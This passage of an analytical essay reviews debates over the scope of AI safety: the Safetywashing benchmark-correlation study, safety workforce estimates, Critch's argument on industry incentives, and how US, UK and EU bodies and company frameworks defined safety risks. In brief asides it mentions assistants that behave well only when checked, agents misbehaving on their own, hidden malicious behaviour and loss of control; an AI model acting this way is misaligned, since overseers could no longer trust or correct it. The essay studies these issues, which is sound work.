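Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made that check for alignment and several other areas. Safetywashing means presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. A company can do this without lying, for example by training a larger model and reporting its higher score on a safety test. The researchers used the following method:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning.
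2. They rescaled each test so that its scores had the same average and spread.
3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This gave each model a single capability score and accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.
4. They compared the ranking of models by capability with the ranking on each safety test, where a higher score always meant safer.

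The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it is

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models have nearly the same order in both rankings, except that the top two swap places and so do the bottom two. Four models have moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite ones give −100%.

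Tests of general capability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test that correlates this strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low.

| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer (alignment) | MT-Bench | 79% |
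| | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Human oversight of superhuman systems | GPQA | 78% |
| | QuALITY | 89% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Avoiding bias | Three tests | −37% to 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −43% to −28% |
| Not giving in to a user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP, three subjects | −88% to −81% |

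They conclude that around half of the safety tests correlate closely with general capability. A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on a test, so gains in capability can improve some aspects of safety and harm others.

Their study of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows how a scoring rule can mix safety with ability. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model always states a confidence of *c* and is right with probability *p*. Its expected score is

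(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

and lower is better. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, and one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second looks better because it is more accurate. Among language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. A measure based only on the first part of the formula had a correlation of 20.1%.

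Scores on tests for alignment and human oversight, which are central to technical safety research, track capability closely, while scores on most bias tests don't. This suggests that the widening didn't loosen standards, because if it had, the weakest tests should be in the areas it added. Ren and colleagues found exceptions, including one version of the BBQ bias test, whose scores had a 77% correlation with capability. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting that version as a safety measure.

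Hendrycks, who led the widening, contributed the idea for this study and co-wrote it. The study defines AI safety within ML research as a set of goals that researchers can empirically separate from general gains in capability. This continues the rule in *Pragmatic AI Safety* that safety researchers should avoid making models more capable as a by-product. Hendrycks was evidently willing to count laws and safety culture as safety measures while holding technical research to a stricter standard before calling it safety research.

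The study also calls alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, but correlations can't establish that. A score that rises with capability can still reflect a real improvement. If stronger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are safer in that respect. The study argues more convincingly that such problems will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on the ones that won't. It is also a little unfair to oversight research. GPQA was designed to supply difficult questions for experiments in which people try to get true answers from a system with more knowledge than they have. A model's own score on the questions doesn't measure whether a method for doing this works, so the high correlation is evidence against using the score as a safety result but not against the research.

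Two studies from 2026 examine the same problem without repeating the calculation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. The accuracy version of BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for new commercial models, yet its rankings resembled those of reasoning tests more than those of other bias tests. A company that improved a model's reasoning could therefore appear to have reduced its bias, even though better tests of bias exist.

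*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety tests for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. When safe and unsafe records were given equal weight, models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. On the official score, a program that labelled everything unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models. Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between two tests among seven models, but it disappeared when they compared 18. The 2024 study's results, which came from 26 models, therefore call for some caution too.

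The finding that greater capability can make safety worse has some later support. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that several tests give preliminary evidence that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Alignment researchers therefore still have problems that larger models won't solve.

### Whether technical research shrank

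Better tests would not help alignment much if alignment researchers had left for policy work. In 2025, one analyst estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same analyst's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. By these estimates, the technical workforce doubled, but its share of the field fell from 75% to 55%.

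The technical share probably fell by less than the raw counts suggest, because the later count includes more organisations. Using the newer list, the analyst also estimated that technical staff grew by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by 30%. At those rates, there would have been about 340 technical and 230 non-technical staff in 2022, and the technical share would have fallen only from 60% to 55%. By either method, the number of technical staff grew but their share of the total fell.

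These numbers are rough, because the analyst estimated each organisation's size from its website, LinkedIn and published work, then assumed that the size had not changed since the organisation was founded. One reader noticed that revisions had consistently raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. "Technical AI safety" is also broader than alignment. Its largest categories are the safety of language models, interpretability (research on how models work inside) and a miscellaneous group that includes work on jailbreaks.

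The count covers people but not money. Funding could change differently from headcount, because experiments on large models need expensive computing power, while a policy institute spends mostly on salaries.

A falling share doesn't mean that policy work took people away from alignment. A lawyer who joins a policy institute would probably not have trained models otherwise. If 1 in 20 of the 400 people added to non-technical work would have done technical research instead, technical research would have lost 20 people to policy while it gained 300.

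Companies that make AI more capable are a much larger competitor for machine learning researchers, so if alignment research is losing effort, most of it is going to capability research. A reader of the count pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. Not all of them do research, but growing at 21% a year, technical safety would take nearly four years to double.

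### Whether industry would pay for alignment anyway

Critch argued in 2020 that some technical researchers should move even though nobody was taking them away. His reason was that companies need products that do what customers want, so they will pay for research on aligning one AI system with one user. They have less reason to work out how many people and many AI systems can live together safely. He scored research areas from 0 to 10 for how much they help existential safety and for how neglected they were, including a forecast for 2030:

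| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Combining many people's preferences | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Making AI systems and companies accountable | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

He called the scores entirely subjective. All five areas are topics in computer science, and he wanted researchers to develop methods that governments could later require companies to use, rather than become lobbyists.

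Critch also made the stronger claim that progress in alignment is generally unhelpful to existential safety, because it brings forward the release of powerful systems and leaves less time for treaties. Whether this is right depends on how companies decide when to release a product. Critch assumed that they release it as soon as it is reliable enough. If a company requires a reliability rating of 6, for example, better alignment research only brings the release date forward, and customers still get a product rated 6.

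Paul Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. If a company waits until its product's reliability and speed scores add up to 12, it might release a product that scores 6 on each. A breakthrough that raised reliability to 8 would let it release a slower product, with a speed of 4. The product might still come out earlier, but it would be more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct.

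Other critics questioned whether industry would do enough. Nisan, a commenter, doubted that products good enough to pass a company's review and avoid immediate lawsuits would be aligned enough to prevent a catastrophe. Nisan added that people may need well-aligned systems before they can build ones that help them negotiate with each other. Rohin Shah partly shared Critch's confidence in companies' incentives. He put the risk of an existential failure of alignment at about 10% if nobody made a special effort to protect the long-term future, and he was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would be adequate.

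Christiano agreed that improving institutions was among the most important things anyone could do, but he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it. This is a good objection to moving alignment researchers into policy, but not to including political scientists. Effort that leaves alignment also doesn't automatically do good elsewhere. Daniel Filan warned that some demands for accountability are unjust or ineffective, for instance when established companies capture a regulator and use it against newcomers.

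Critch was right that companies would invest in alignment. Krueger describes how alignment went from a subject most AI researchers dismissed to a central part of making language models useful. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also fits Critch's idea that companies wait for a certain level of reliability before release, since better alignment would presumably have let OpenAI release the model on schedule. But the decision is also evidence that commercial motives had not produced a dependable alignment method by late 2026.

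Commercial incentives are probably weakest for faults that customers can't see. A customer will complain about an assistant that ignores instructions, but may never notice one that behaves well only when someone is checking. Critch's argument therefore gives independent researchers a better reason to choose their alignment problems carefully than to leave alignment.

### If powerful AI arrives soon

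Critch's concern about treaties depends on governments having time to negotiate them. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous within two or three years may think that reforming institutions is hopeless. On this view, researchers have to get alignment right at the start, while institutions can be revised if the first version fails. If AI instead develops over decades, researchers can correct their technical mistakes as they go, and the quality of institutions may matter most.

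One reply is that governments also need years of preparation. Writing about demands that governments and the public would make over the next 10 to 30 years, Critch argued that lawmakers rarely require what looks technically impossible, so researchers should start on solutions before anyone demands them. A company can easily persuade people that a demand is unreasonable if the method for meeting it is ten years away, but less easily if it is one year away.

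This reply is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because work that takes ten years won't help if dangerous AI arrives in three. The choice between projects depends on how likely each arrival date is and how much each project would reduce risk. Suppose an institutional project needs six years, a technical project needs two, and there is a 60% chance that dangerous AI takes longer than six years and a 40% chance that it takes between two and six. The technical project will finish in time in either case, while the institutional one has a 60% chance of doing so. The institutional project is still the better choice if its success would reduce risk by more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as much as the technical project's.

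Some institutional measures are also quicker than some technical research. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, commented on Critch's post that such companies must keep records of how they develop and test their products. A regulator can audit the records and keep a product off the market. Holtman thought governments could apply the same rules to AI without any technical advance. In contrast, the mathematical theory of what an agent is, which Critch also discussed, is unlikely to produce a usable safeguard in two years. So someone who expects dangerous AI soon has a reason to prefer quick projects, whether institutional or technical.

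Governments can also give alignment researchers more time. If 600 people work on technical safety for three years, they do 1,800 years of work. An agreement that delayed dangerous AI by one year would add 600, as much as 200 extra researchers would contribute over the original three years. Even if a campaign raised the chance of such an agreement by only 10 percentage points, its expected benefit would be 60 years of work. That would equal the work lost if 20 researchers left technical safety for three years to run the campaign. This calculation assumes that all research time is equally useful. If Amodei is right that researchers learn more about the dangers from more capable models, the extra year would be worth more than an average one. An agreement that companies evaded would be worth much less.

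### Public concern and research effort

Critics of existential risk research make the opposite charge, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how great their impact would be, and in the third they rated all three.

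In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their belief that it could cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. The third experiment gave weaker evidence for the second effect. In every group in that experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The one contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had planned 69 tests across the three experiments, and with so many, some differences will appear by chance. After correction for the number of tests, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). There was no drop in the larger third experiment.

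The commentary *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* takes the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because reading five headlines once is very different from years of news coverage. The experiments are still good evidence against a large, immediate effect.

The experiments provide little evidence about research effort. A participant can become more worried about extinction and bias at the same time, but a researcher can spend a given week on only one of them, and a foundation can award the same grant only once. The participants were also members of the public, who don't decide what laboratories study. And the experiments tested whether fear of extinction reduces concern about present harms, while the complaint about the widening is that other concerns take effort away from alignment.

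Public concern can still affect research through politics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners who talk about present harms may win more support for regulating AI. Whether this helps alignment research depends on what voters then ask for. A government could respond to fears about unemployment by retraining workers and spend nothing on alignment.

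## Who adopted the wider scope, and who narrowed it again

Teachers, governments and companies have had to decide what counts as AI safety in order to fit a course into a limited number of weeks, give a public institute its mandate, or list the dangers to test for before releasing a model. Their decisions between 2023 and 2026 show that the three kinds of widening were received very differently. The strongest disputes were over adding harms such as discrimination.

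### The textbook and its readers

The publisher of Hendrycks's textbook recommends it for courses on AI safety, AI ethics, AI policy and the effects of AI on society. Three academics endorse it in the opening pages. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, praises its account of the coordination problems that societies will have to solve, so he accepts causes of risk outside the model. David Krueger recommends it to anyone who wants to understand "the full complexities of AI risk". Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, says it is worth reading even for people who disagree with some of Hendrycks's arguments, because of its unique coverage of the field's technical and social sides.

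Barak's endorsement is the most informative of the three because he separates the book's scope from its conclusions. A lecturer could assign the chapters on game theory and safety engineering and still doubt that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. But publishers print only favourable comments, and all three endorsers work in computer science or engineering. None of them mentions the chapter on fairness and wellbeing. Their praise is some evidence that technical researchers welcome a wider range of causes and remedies, but little evidence that they welcome a wider range of harms.

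The Center for AI Safety, which produced the book, also teaches it in a virtual course. Smith (2025), the Center's programme manager, wrote in *AI Safety & Society Textbook* that more than 500 students had taken the course. Those students enrolled with the Center, so the figure doesn't measure how many universities have adopted the book.

### A broad mandate in Washington

The first US AI Safety Institute grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation; displace workers; stifle competition; and endanger national security.

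The Department of Commerce announced the institute two days later in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), which put more emphasis on technical work. The institute would develop standards for testing models, particularly the most advanced ones, and for identifying AI-generated content. The announcement mentions "known impacts" of AI but doesn't name discrimination. Akin Gump, a law firm, includes discrimination and privacy among the institute's subjects in its summary, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The mandate was therefore broad, though more because of the order than the announcement.

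The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the President, then urged the institute to use all of that breadth. Its members came from universities, a trade union body and companies including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) states that "AI safety is expansive" and accepts all three kinds of widening:

- **Causes.** Evaluators should examine organisations, institutions and power as well as engineering faults. The committee cites the collapse of the Quebec Bridge in 1907, along with Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.
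- **Harms.** Safety includes bias and discrimination as well as weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- **Remedies.** The government should use impact assessments and public participation alongside technical tests, and it needs social scientists as well as engineers.

The committee drew on the research behind the wider scope. It quoted Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on model-level safety two months after they published it, and it cited an early version of *Unsafe at any AUC*. It also used Weidinger and colleagues' finding that 86% of evaluations of generative AI covered only what a system can do.

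The committee's case for considering wider causes is good, because bridges and reactors have failed for organisational reasons. Its case for including wider harms is weaker. It argues that a narrow view gives an incomplete picture of safety, but this assumes that those harms are safety problems. One of its examples is a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians with darker skin. Such a car would be unsafe even under the narrowest definition, since it might run people over, so the example doesn't show that an unfair loan decision is also a safety problem.

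### The warning about "woke AI"

The committee had heard from its experts on 5 March 2024, and Albergotti reported on the meeting three days later. One attendee told him that the wider definition mixed political subjects, such as content moderation, with nonpartisan ones, such as preventing biological weapons. The danger was that conservatives would come to see AI safety as another name for "woke AI".

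This was plausible because Google's Gemini model had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and the investor and writer Mike Solana accused people concerned with diversity of deliberately confusing it with threats to civilisation. The committee still published its broad definition two months after the meeting.

### Britain drops the word "safety"

The United Kingdom's Labour government was the first to narrow the scope. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would study how people could use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, commit fraud or sexually abuse children.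 A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

This list doesn't separate future catastrophes from present harms, since fraud and child abuse images are already common. The government was willing to widen the range of harms as long as they were crimes or threats to national security. It also remained concerned about losing control of AI. Kyle (2025) warned Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

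Kyle gave economic growth as one reason for the change. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) also wrote that it brought the institute into line with public expectations. He added that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That division of labour is sensible if the other programmes have enough money and staff, but he gave no figures for either.

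Ministers also claimed that little had changed. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same and that the team had "always focused on" these priorities. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These claims are only partly right, because the plans published when the government set up the institute in November 2023 included testing for biased outputs and other effects on society. McKeon (2025), in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, described the change as dropping a subject, which fits those plans better than Kyle's account.

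Experts quoted in LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025) worried that national security was replacing safety. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) made a different criticism, which applies even if safety means only national security. It pointed to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and warned that military use of advanced AI creates security risks of its own, because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

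### The American institute changes its name

The US followed on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

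The new mandate is narrower than the British one. The U.S. Department of Commerce doesn't list loss of control among the risks, though it does ask CAISI to look for hidden malicious behaviour in AI systems from rival countries. It also limits the remedies. CAISI will help companies develop voluntary standards and try to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The mandate leaves out much more than bias, including the main concern of people who care only about human extinction.

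Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the change as the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, with bipartisan support. Carvao's *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* (2025) described a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's reading fits the fact that testing continued in the same agency, with agreements between government and developers, but the instructions about what the tests are for fit Carvao's better.

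### Whether the wide definition was to blame

Much of what the attendee feared happened. In early March 2025, the institute's parent agency told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. In July, the administration told the agency in its *2025 AI Action Plan* to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risk.

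President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop buying from companies whose chatbots show what the administration considers partisan bias. According to Michigan Public (2025), he attacked "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, and his order called diversity and inclusion policies an "existential threat" to reliable AI. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* traces this hostility to his first-term complaint that social media companies silenced conservatives, which would make it older than the argument about what AI safety means.

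There are other reasons to think that the change of government mattered more than the definition:

- Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He was dismissing safety in general, including the narrow kind.
- The job cuts that threatened the institute that month were part of a purge of probationary employees across the federal government. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) notes that most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new.
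- The instruction to partner scientists removed "AI safety" itself as well as "AI fairness".

The British case comes closest to testing whether the wide definition led the institutes to drop the word "safety". Alondra Nelson had criticised the UK institute for being too narrow, yet it dropped the word before the American one did. Labour had been in power for seven months by then, so the renaming did not follow directly from an election. But it came days after Vance's speech, and Fortune (2025) found Kyle's remarks very similar in tone. The comparison is imperfect because the British plans had also included some social harms, but it counts against the idea that a narrow definition would have protected the word.

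The wide definition probably affected what officials cut first. Both governments singled out bias, by name or by implication, and an institute that had never mentioned discrimination would have given its opponents fewer examples. Attitudes varied within the US administration. According to another article in Fortune (2025), Lutnick had praised the agency's AI work at his confirmation hearing only weeks before the planned cuts. Despite its hostility to the language of safety, the same administration had by September 2026 backed one safety measure, the voluntary White House accord on outside scrutiny of AI companies.

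### Which risks the European code requires companies to assess

In Europe, the argument was about the text of a law, the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which describes how companies can meet those duties, quotes the Act's definition of "systemic risk". The definition has two main conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and it must have a significant impact, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

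The third draft of the code, from March 2025, listed risks to fundamental rights only in an appendix of risks that a provider might consider. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) open letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), whose signatories include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's charity 5Rights, answered the drafters' reasons for this one by one. CDT's own paper, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), answered another.

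| Drafters' reason for making these risks optional | Critics' answer |
|---|---|
| Many companies already use safety frameworks, and building on them makes compliance easier | Only one of the frameworks the drafters cited seriously addresses human rights and child abuse images |
| The risks arise more clearly in finished applications | They also depend on how the developer trains and adjusts the model |
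| Systemic risks must come from high-impact capabilities | The law names fundamental rights and counts a model's reach |
| Other laws, such as data protection law, deal with these risks better | Those laws don't cover the particular risks from general-purpose models |

The third disagreement is the hardest to settle because different parts of the definition support each side. The law does name fundamental rights, as the critics say, but it also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and much less capable software can already make fake intimate images. The best evidence for the critics would be a harm that grows as models improve. CDT offers one possible example, citing research in which larger models understood an American dialect better but became more biased in other ways against its speakers.

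Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act also objected that assessing risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Their account of the law's purpose deserves some weight because they helped write it, but companies and courts have to follow the text that Parliament passed.

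The final code of July 2025 is a compromise. Providers must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other possible systemic risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), this list must cover risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the wellbeing of society.

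A company might conclude that discrimination isn't specific to its model's advanced capabilities, and it would then have no further duty to reduce that risk under this part of the code. It can't exclude the risk of biological weapons in the same way. Providers must again examine risks to rights, but the code guards against these less strongly than against the four named risks.

Some of the critics accepted this. Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the AI Act for Parliament, told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on rights (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation WITNESS welcomed the clearer definition of systemic risk, but it had also wanted sociotechnical evaluation to be an integral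 part of every risk assessment.

### Safety culture as a written duty

The same code largely accepts organisational causes of risk. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. Companies should tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and must not retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities.

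Companies also have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious breach of cybersecurity | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident and must include a root cause analysis. CDT and its allies object to none of these duties in their letter. The dispute was about the list of harms, while the code set out organisational remedies in considerable detail.

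The deadlines do have a gap, because they run from when a company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so a report two weeks after the attack began would have met a five-day limit. The code's rules on monitoring and near misses matter more here, because the deadline doesn't start running if a company misses its own alarms.

### One international report, two uses

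Both sides in these disputes cited the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which Bengio chaired. Kyle cited its warning that models themselves could become dangerous in the same letter that explained the institute would not work on bias. CDT and its allies quoted its statement that bias, privacy violations and abusive images were already well-established harms. The report supports both sides because it collects evidence on many risks but does not specify which of them a particular agency should handle.

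The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It uses "systemic" for the effects of widespread AI use across society, a third meaning distinct from the EU's and the 2021 agenda's. The 2025 edition counted bias as a malfunction and included job losses, dependence on a few companies, environmental damage and threats to privacy among the systemic risks.

The 2026 edition kept the three groups but covered fewer subjects. Its systemic risks are the effects on jobs and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to think and choose for themselves. Its malfunctions are unreliability and loss of control, and bias no longer has its own section among them. The editors were concentrating on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the shorter list doesn't mean they thought the other harms had gone away. The narrowing affected causes outside the model less than it affected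 the additional harms.

### The dangers that trigger company safeguards

Companies' own safety frameworks are narrower still. They set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. The table lists the main dangers covered by three companies' thresholds, based on framework versions published between 2024 and 2025.

| Company and version | Dangers |
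|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that can carry out AI research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI that can carry out AI research |

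The companies differ most on manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion in an earlier version of its framework but removed it in April 2025, choosing to handle it through rules on how people may use its products. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September, two months after the EU code made it one of the four risks that providers must always assess. The timing suggests that the code may have had some influence, but the company could have had its own reasons.

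None of the three sets a threshold for discrimination. The open letter to the Commission similarly criticizes Google's and Meta's frameworks for leaving out bias. The companies may test for bias under other policies, but finding it in a model wouldn't trigger the safeguards these frameworks promise.

None sets a threshold for structural risk either. Part of the reason is practical, as it was when Google DeepMind left structural risks out of its technical safety plan. Evaluators can test whether a model helps a novice make a virus, but they can't test one model to learn how a hundred firms will behave once they all have it. The thresholds for automated AI research come closest, since AI that speeds up its own development could intensify an AI race, but companies still measure them by what one model can do.

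Anthropic's February 2026 policy goes further in one respect. It treats competition as a cause of risk by making the company's promise to delay depend on what competitors are doing. But this also weakens the promise as competitors become more careless, which is when structural risk is likely to be growing.
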